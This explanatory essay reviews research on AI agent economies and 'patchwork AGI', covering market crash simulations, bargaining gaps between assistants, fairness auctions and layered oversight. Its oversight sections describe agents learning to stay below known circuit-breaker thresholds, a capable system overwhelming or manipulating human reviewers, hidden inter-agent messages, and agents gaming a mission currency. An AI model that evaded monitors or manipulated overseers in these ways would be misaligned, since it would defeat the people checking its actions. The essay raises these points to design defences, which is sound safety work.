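Markets, like norms, are a way to coordinate agents that serve different people. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when AI agents buy, sell and bargain with one another faster than people can supervise. The paper presents a forecast and a set of designs. It reports no experiments, and the evidence for both the forecast and the designs comes from other research.

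### Origin and permeability

A sandbox economy is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. Tomašev and colleagues classify these economies by two properties. The origin is intentional if someone designed the economy, and emergent if it grew out of many separate decisions to use agents. Permeability is how far events in the sandbox economy and the human economy can affect each other. These examples illustrate the four combinations:

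| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Researchers build a market where agents trade with play money | A company lets agents trade its employees' real belongings |
| Emergent | Agents start swapping computing time for credits that no shop or bank accepts | Assistants from many companies book hotels and pay with their users' cards |

Tomašev and colleagues think a fully sealed sandbox would be useless, because agents have to obtain things that people want. At the other extreme, an emergent and fully permeable sandbox is just AI agents taking part in the existing economy.

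They expect something close to that extreme. They write that unless something changes, a vast and probably permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. This is more a starting assumption than a conclusion, though they support it by pointing to the rapid spread of agents and of shared technical standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol for communication between agents. Assistants already book tables at ordinary restaurants, which is consistent with the forecast.

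They also argue that no single actor controls permeability. A bank can refuse payments from agents, but this achieves little if its customers leave for competitors that accept them. Lowering permeability is therefore a collective action problem, like getting every assistant to stop over-booking. The argument is convincing for companies but weaker for governments. Tomašev and colleagues mention laws that would ban transactions with unregistered agents, and a large country that enforced such a law could lower permeability a good deal within its borders.

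### Contagion and the flash crash

In the "flash crash" of 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Trading algorithms react to prices in fractions of a second, and their trades change the prices that other algorithms react to, so a small fall can quickly become a large one. Tomašev and colleagues fear that a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the human economy if the sandbox is permeable enough.

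Today's language-model agents are much slower than high-frequency trading algorithms. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source system in which several language-model agents discuss a stock before trading. Even in its fastest configuration, it typically took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision, while high-frequency algorithms take less than 0.0001 seconds.

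Slow agents can still make a market crash worse. Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one stock. Each agent held 300 shares and decided every four minutes whether to buy or sell, using probabilities the researchers had measured in real language models. After a shock the size of the 2010 crash, the price fell 9.2% without the agents and 17.3% with 400 agents based on a model that tends to sell when prices drop. In another test, one fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold all its shares at once and all the orders arrived within one four-minute cycle.

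These crashes came from agents doing the same thing, so it matters how similar different models are. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate each trade into two parts: a correction that moves the price towards the stock's true value, and a remainder. Suppose the remainders of N traders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then

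(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 0.55σ² with ten traders and about 0.5σ² with a thousand. When Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, they found a floor of about half a single model's variance.

More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. In the cooperation games, by contrast, the developer mattered more than capability. If the result holds more widely, using models from several companies may not provide much protection. The result rests on only 21 pairs of models, though.

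Similar agents can make market prices more accurate when their information is sound. In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments claiming that the stock's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only language-model agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of the random traders. But the comments told agents to trade on the lower figure, and the market had no better-informed traders who could profit by correcting the price. The experiment shows how shared misinformation can distort a market, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen.

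The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls flash crashes and simultaneous selling by similar agents "mechanistically plausible", which fairly describes this evidence. The simulations don't test whether a crash would spread to the rest of the economy. They also model a stock market, where everyone sees one price and can sell immediately. A market for computing time might work this way, but one for holiday flats would not. Prices recovered quickly after the 2010 crash, so it is a better precedent for sudden collapse than for lasting damage.

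### Fast negotiation between unequal assistants

Trouble could also come from an agent economy that runs smoothly. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which assistants bargain for their users far more often than people could. Users with better assistants would get better deals, and could spend the gains on even better assistants.

They rely on *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) for evidence that better assistants get better deals. Nine language models bargained over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale. Negotiations that reached 30 rounds without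 agreement counted as failures.

To measure the cost of a weaker assistant, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 cases in which seven pairings all reached a deal:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
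| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

A weak buyer paid up to about 2% more, and a weak seller received 7% to 14% less. The effect on a seller's profit can be much larger. One car in the study had a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596. At the average discounts in the table, a DeepSeek-R1 seller facing a DeepSeek-R1 buyer would make about $3,750 on it, and a GPT-3.5 seller would make about $700.

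Weak models also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to a price above its user's budget in 11.8% of negotiations and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models did so less than 5% of the time. Some buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the retail price.

In one result that doesn't fit the pattern of the rich pulling ahead, buyers with larger budgets bargained less hard. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. A wealthy user whose assistant knows what she can afford may therefore overpay.

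Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of unequal skill but did not test speed. Someone who pays 2% too much on every purchase loses 2% of their spending whether each deal takes a second or a day. Speed adds to the inequality if faster agents reach the best deals first, and there is some evidence that they would. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents tended to choose the first proposal they received, which rewards sellers for answering quickly.

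It may also be possible to narrow the skill gap. In the negotiation benchmark *PieArena* (2026), supporting software built around the model helped weaker models a lot and the strongest ones much less.

The best evidence from real users is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and let an AI agent trade their belongings for a week without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but employees exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of them. In that version, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other versions, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

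For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Employees didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. The participants were volunteers from one company, so other users might be more likely to notice.

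### An auction with equal credits

Tomašev and colleagues borrow a remedy from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed judging fairness by an imaginary auction in which everyone starts with the same purchasing power. In their version, every user gets an equal number of credits. Assistants use these to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data or priority in a queue, and bid more for what their users want most. If two users want the same hotel room, one assistant could also give it up in return for credits from the other, to spend on something else. This might make users more willing to accept an assistant that yields.

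The result is fair if it passes Dworkin's envy test, meaning no user would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

In an invented example, A and B each have 100 credits and want one of two holiday flats. A values the beach flat at 80 and the station flat at 40. B values them at 60 and 70. Unspent credits count at face value. A buys the beach flat for 50, and B buys the station flat for either 30 or 70.

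| User and price paid | Value of own flat and credits | Value of the other's flat and credits |
|---|---|---|
| A pays 50, B pays 30 | A: 80 + 50 = 130 | A: 40 + 70 = 110 |
| B pays 30 | B: 70 + 70 = 140 | B: 60 + 50 = 110 |
| B pays 70 | B: 70 + 30 = 100 | B: 60 + 50 = 110 |

If the station flat costs 30, neither user envies the other, but at any price above 60, B envies A. If B has a weaker assistant that pays 70, B gets the right flat but would rather have A's flat and credits. Equal credits therefore do not make up for differences in the assistants' skill, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge.

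Better auction rules can prevent some mistakes. If the winner pays only the highest losing bid, and A never bids more than the 40 that the station flat is worth to A, B's assistant can bid 70 and still pay no more than 40. This rule doesn't help if the assistant misunderstands what B wants. Envy may also be hard to detect, since Anthropic's employees rated their deals as equally fair with either agent. Anyone running such an auction would need a check that doesn't depend on users complaining.

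The auction also leaves out people who have no assistant or don't want one in the market. Tomašev and colleagues say these people would need an additional mechanism but don't design one.

### Separate currencies and credentials

Agents could trade in their own currency instead of ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues think this would partly insulate the ordinary economy, because a collapse in the agent currency would not directly change prices in dollars. People would still need to exchange it for ordinary money, so the researchers want regulation and some human oversight of those exchanges. Exchange also complicates the auction, because users no longer start as equals if they can buy extra credits with dollars, but the credits are less useful if they can't. Some designs for local community currencies ban exchange or set a low limit on it.

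Agents also need to know whom they are dealing with. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed certificate that shows who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. A marketplace might issue one to a selling agent that has completed a number of deals. The seller shows it to a buyer's agent, which checks the signature. The buyer still has to trust the marketplace, and a good record does not guarantee good behaviour in the next deal. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules. A related credential would prove that an account belongs to a unique human, so nobody could collect several shares of the free credits by inventing users.

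Cryptography could help with the budget problem that Zhu and colleagues found. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A buyer's agent could use one to show that it can afford a flat without disclosing its full budget. The agent would still have to withhold its budget if the seller asked for it.

### Oversight and liability

Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of oversight:

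1. Automated monitors watch the market in real time, enforce simple rules and flag signs of fraud or instability.
2. Automated adjudicators review what the monitors flag. They can put a temporary hold on an account or transaction while they collect evidence.
3. Human experts decide the cases that are new, complex or especially important.

All three tiers would rely on tamper-proof records of what each agent did. The design sensibly saves human attention for hard cases, but it depends on the monitors detecting problems. If monitors and traders use similar models, the same false report might mislead both. Ross and colleagues cite earlier research finding that more capable models agree more often on wrong answers, and that this weakens one AI system's oversight of another.

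When agents cause harm, someone has to pay for it, but investigators may not be able to tell whether the cause was the underlying model, a user's request, an attack by another agent or the interaction itself. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as it treats a corporation. But a group of agents with different owners may lack the assets and registered address that a corporation has. The idea also fits emergent failures poorly. The assistants that over-book restaurant tables do harm together without coordinating, so it is unclear whether they form a group.

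### Mission economies and pilots

The most ambitious proposal is a "mission economy", an idea associated with the economist Mariana Mazzucato, in which governments steer markets towards a public goal such as limiting climate change. Agents would earn currency for contributing to the goal. Tomašev and colleagues report that mission-based policies have yet to succeed in many of the areas where people have proposed them. They also list five published criticisms: the policies define goals too simply, rely too much on top-down control, involve too narrow a range of people, favour chosen industries and have unintended effects. Agents may also find ways to earn the currency without advancing the goal.

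Researchers and companies have tried some parts of this programme. Communities have run local currencies for people, and developers already use the communication standards. Tomašev and colleagues cite early proof-of-concept studies in which agents bid with a self-contained currency, with promising results if the agents could plan ahead. In Project Deal, agents with equal budgets traded real goods, but they haggled instead of bidding in an auction and used ordinary money.

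Tomašev and colleagues call for supervised pilots on limited tasks, such as running a university campus's energy grid, managing a city's delivery vehicles or sharing water among farms. In a pilot of the auction, researchers could borrow from Anthropic's design by giving randomly chosen users a weaker assistant. They could also record what each user wants before the bidding starts, so that they could find envy the users had missed.

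## General intelligence from groups of agents, and the proposed defences

An agent economy could also become able to do things that none of its members can do alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first arrive in this way, which they call patchwork AGI. Most safety methods assume that one institution builds a single powerful system and can test it before release, but patchwork AGI might have no such institution behind it.

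### Why a network might get there first

The argument starts from the uneven skills of AI models. A model may solve a doctoral-level problem and then fail at a trivial one, so no single model can do everything people do. Agents also differ in their tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that guides its work. Scaffolding often makes an agent better at one kind of task and worse at others.

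Cost encourages specialisation too. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Shared communication standards then let specialised agents find one another and combine their skills.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report that a group of agents can produce although no member could do so alone. Agent A, the coordinator, has agent B find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A turns the results into a summary.

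This example illustrates division of labour better than it does a new kind of capability. The agents differ mainly in their tools, and a strong model with all the tools could probably write the report itself. The larger claim is that enough such combinations, across enough subjects, would add up to general capability.

How soon this might happen depends partly on how easily businesses can adopt agents. The network stays sparse if connecting agents to existing work remains expensive, but it could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards if common standards make connecting them almost free. The change could also be sudden, for instance if someone introduces a coordinator that is much better at assigning tasks.

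A patchwork AGI might go unnoticed because developers usually test agents one at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve, across a wide range of subjects. More specifically, they would track:

- the difficulty of the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete
- how often new collaborations produce new capabilities
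- whether some agents settle into stable, closely connected clusters, which might act as "intelligence cores"

Someone would need to know what each agent can do alone and which agents work together. The operator of a designed market could collect this information, but in a network that grew by accident, probably nobody would have it.

### Do stronger single models weaken the case?

As evidence that single models are limited, the paper says that most can manage only software tasks of less than three hours. The figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model spends working.

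For the strongest models, the three-hour figure was already out of date when Tomašev and colleagues revised their paper in May 2026. That month, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used them for METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

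AI models' skills are still uneven. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

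These weaknesses support the patchwork argument only if they differ between agents. If three agents each fail at 30 of 100 kinds of task and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail at only about three kinds (0.3³ is 2.7%). But if they all fail at the same 30, the group does too. Poor judgement looks like a shared weakness, and Ross and colleagues also found in trading experiments that different companies' models make similar errors.

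People could supply skills the agents lack. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if its agents hired people for narrow tasks but set the goals and coordinated the work themselves. But if the agents lacked judgement, they would have to hand over more than narrow tasks.

Stronger single models weaken the prediction that a network will reach AGI first. They weaken the case for safeguards less, because a network of stronger agents can also do more harm. Tomašev and colleagues intend their proposals to apply also to groups of systems that are each generally intelligent.

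### Teams that someone builds and networks that nobody designs

A company that assembles a team of agents can test the whole team, limit its permissions and switch it off. Tomašev and colleagues therefore worry more about networks that form without a designer, when agents from different owners buy services from one another. But their financial-report example is closer to an assembled team, because a coordinator assigns all the work. They give no example of an undesigned network that has become generally capable.

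The same difficulty affects a more confident version of the idea. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) also suggest that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents" in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. They compare this with the evolution of multicellular life and human culture, whereas Tomašev and colleagues draw mostly on markets and companies. James Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) had already rejected the idea of a single, self-improving mind in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, calling it "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". Past transitions in evolution make a social route to AGI plausible, but they can't establish that AI will follow it.

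Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes Bratton and his co-authors, who locate collective intelligence in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold". Neely, who advises organisations on AI governance, concludes that accountability must lie in the scaffold too, with a named person answerable for the whole system. This is sensible for a team of agents run by one company, but a network that nobody designed has no single scaffold and no obvious person to name.

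### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, chosen so that one failure does not defeat them all.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Shape how agents behave as a group | Controlled access to the outside world, circuit breakers, fees, deposits |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Resistance to attacks, reliable shutdown, a separate sandbox for each agent |
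| Monitoring and oversight | Find problems that the rules did not anticipate | Live risk tracking, independent human overseers, simulated attacks |
| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Liability law, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

They suggest that a group of agents might even be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret one system's internal reasoning. Hidden messages like those in Hammond and colleagues' experiment would reduce this advantage.

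**Circuit breakers.** Stock exchanges already pause trading when prices move too sharply. In an agent market, the process would be:

1. Automated monitors track warning signs, such as price swings, a surge in transactions or one group of agents hoarding computing power.
2. If a sign passes its threshold, the market slows the agents involved, for example by raising their transaction costs or limiting their requests.
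3. In the most serious cases, the market pauses all non-essential activity.
4. Analysts classify the problem and contain it if necessary, and then full activity resumes.

Automation matters because agents can act together before a person can respond, as in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash. But agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues want some triggers to be secret and change over time.

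**A fee on redundant data.** If one agent fills a shared database with near-duplicates, every other agent that searches it gets worse results and pays more for each search. Under the proposal, software would compare each new entry with the verified ones already there. An agent would pay a high fee for an entry that was 95% redundant and a low fee for one that was new and verifiable.

This is a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes people pay for the harm they impose on others. In the over-booking example, the tax would be 9 points, the total harm to the other users. An assistant would then over-book only if its user had an exceptional need, worth more than 9 points.

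The data fee is harder to set because similarity is a poor measure of value. For example, independent confirmation of an important fact may look redundant. Tomašev and colleagues accept that repetition is sometimes useful and that different uses would need different ways to estimate information's value.

In one proposed defence, an agent places a deposit in escrow before taking on a high-consequence task. If an independent AI overseer verifies that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the harmed party or an insurance pool.

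The deposit, like the cancellation fee for over-booking, has to be larger if the overseer misses some cases. If an agent would gain 100 from causing harm and the overseer catches one case in four, the deposit must exceed 400 to deter it. A deposit that large may exclude smaller businesses.

Deposits also offer little protection against emergent failures. An assistant that over-books for its user is not malicious, and an overseer who examines only that assistant may not find it negligent. A Pigouvian fee works better because it depends on the effect on other people and requires no proof of fault.

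All of these devices and parts of the monitoring layer rely on automated judgement. If four independent layers each missed one harmful action in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. But if every layer relied on the same model, a deception that fooled that model might get past them all.

### Leaks, undercutting and overload

The first layer would separate agents from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved channels, and people would check actions such as payments before they took effect. Permeability is again a problem, and the stakes are higher here. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that every channel that makes the market useful could also let a dangerous capability out. They suggest small pilots to learn which channels are safe enough.

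Competition could also weaken the safeguards. Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent may lose business to a cheaper and faster one. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for agents with safety certificates, but they concede that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance. Customers also have little reason to pay extra for safety that mainly benefits other people.

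Human reviewers may be unable to keep up. If a market produced a million consequential actions a day and each reviewer could check 200, it would need 5,000 reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. The tiered oversight proposed for agent economies would reduce the workload only if its monitors notice the actions that matter.

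The defences also need someone to run the market, register every agent and enforce the rules, but the main worry is a network that forms without anyone in charge. Governments could require agents to join a supervised market, but this would create a central authority that powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself might capture. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and offer no detailed solution.

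### Responsibility in chains of agents

When agents hire other agents, it can be unclear who should be held responsible for a mistake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that responsibility should follow the chain of contracts. Suppose agent A hires B, and B hires C for part of the job. A has no contract with C and may be unable to observe it, so B checks C's work and sends A signed evidence of the check. A verifies B's own work and confirms that B checked C's. If C's mistake causes A a loss, A holds B liable, and B can seek compensation from C.

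This prevents B from just blaming its subcontractor, but it doesn't help people outside the chain. A diner who can't get a table because ten assistants overbooked has no contract with any of them, so they would need legal protection.

Long chains of delegation also make misunderstandings more likely. Agents tend to carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule, even if it no longer reflects what the user wanted. If each handover preserved the user's intent 95% of the time, ten handovers would preserve it only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests. They also propose "liability firebreaks", where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority.

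Asking too often would also cause problems, because people who receive constant requests start approving them without much thought. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against putting people in a chain just to take the blame for outcomes they can't control.

To stop agents from undercutting others by skipping safety checks, the researchers propose "safety floors", which are mandatory checks for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data. These are stronger than a price premium for certified agents because no agent could legally gain an advantage by skipping them. Regulators would still have to catch agents that skipped them.

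Another rule would let an agent delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. Otherwise, the agent has to divide the task into parts whose results can be verified. This suits code, which people can often test automatically, but is much less suited to choosing a research direction, where no simple test can show whether the choice was right. *AESP* (2026), a proposal for an agent payment protocol, points out that the framework is still conceptual.

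### Funding for the missing tools

The risks now extend beyond simulations. In 2026, METR investigated how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. In June of that year, Google DeepMind offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, together with partners including Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

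Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) warns that new collective behaviours and capabilities can emerge suddenly when large groups of agents interact. It admits that "we lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor these transitions". The proposed signs of patchwork AGI are therefore a research plan, and nobody can yet rely on them as an alarm. The call has four priorities:

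- realistic testbeds, such as virtual marketplaces and simulated workflows across several organisations
- the science of agent networks, including how group capabilities grow and how networks fail
- tests of the systems that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments
- ways to monitor agents after release and limit the harm they do together

Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and Google DeepMind expected to announce the recipients that autumn. Researchers could use the testbeds to gather evidence on the market devices fairly quickly, by running the same simulated economy with and without a circuit breaker, a fee or a deposit.
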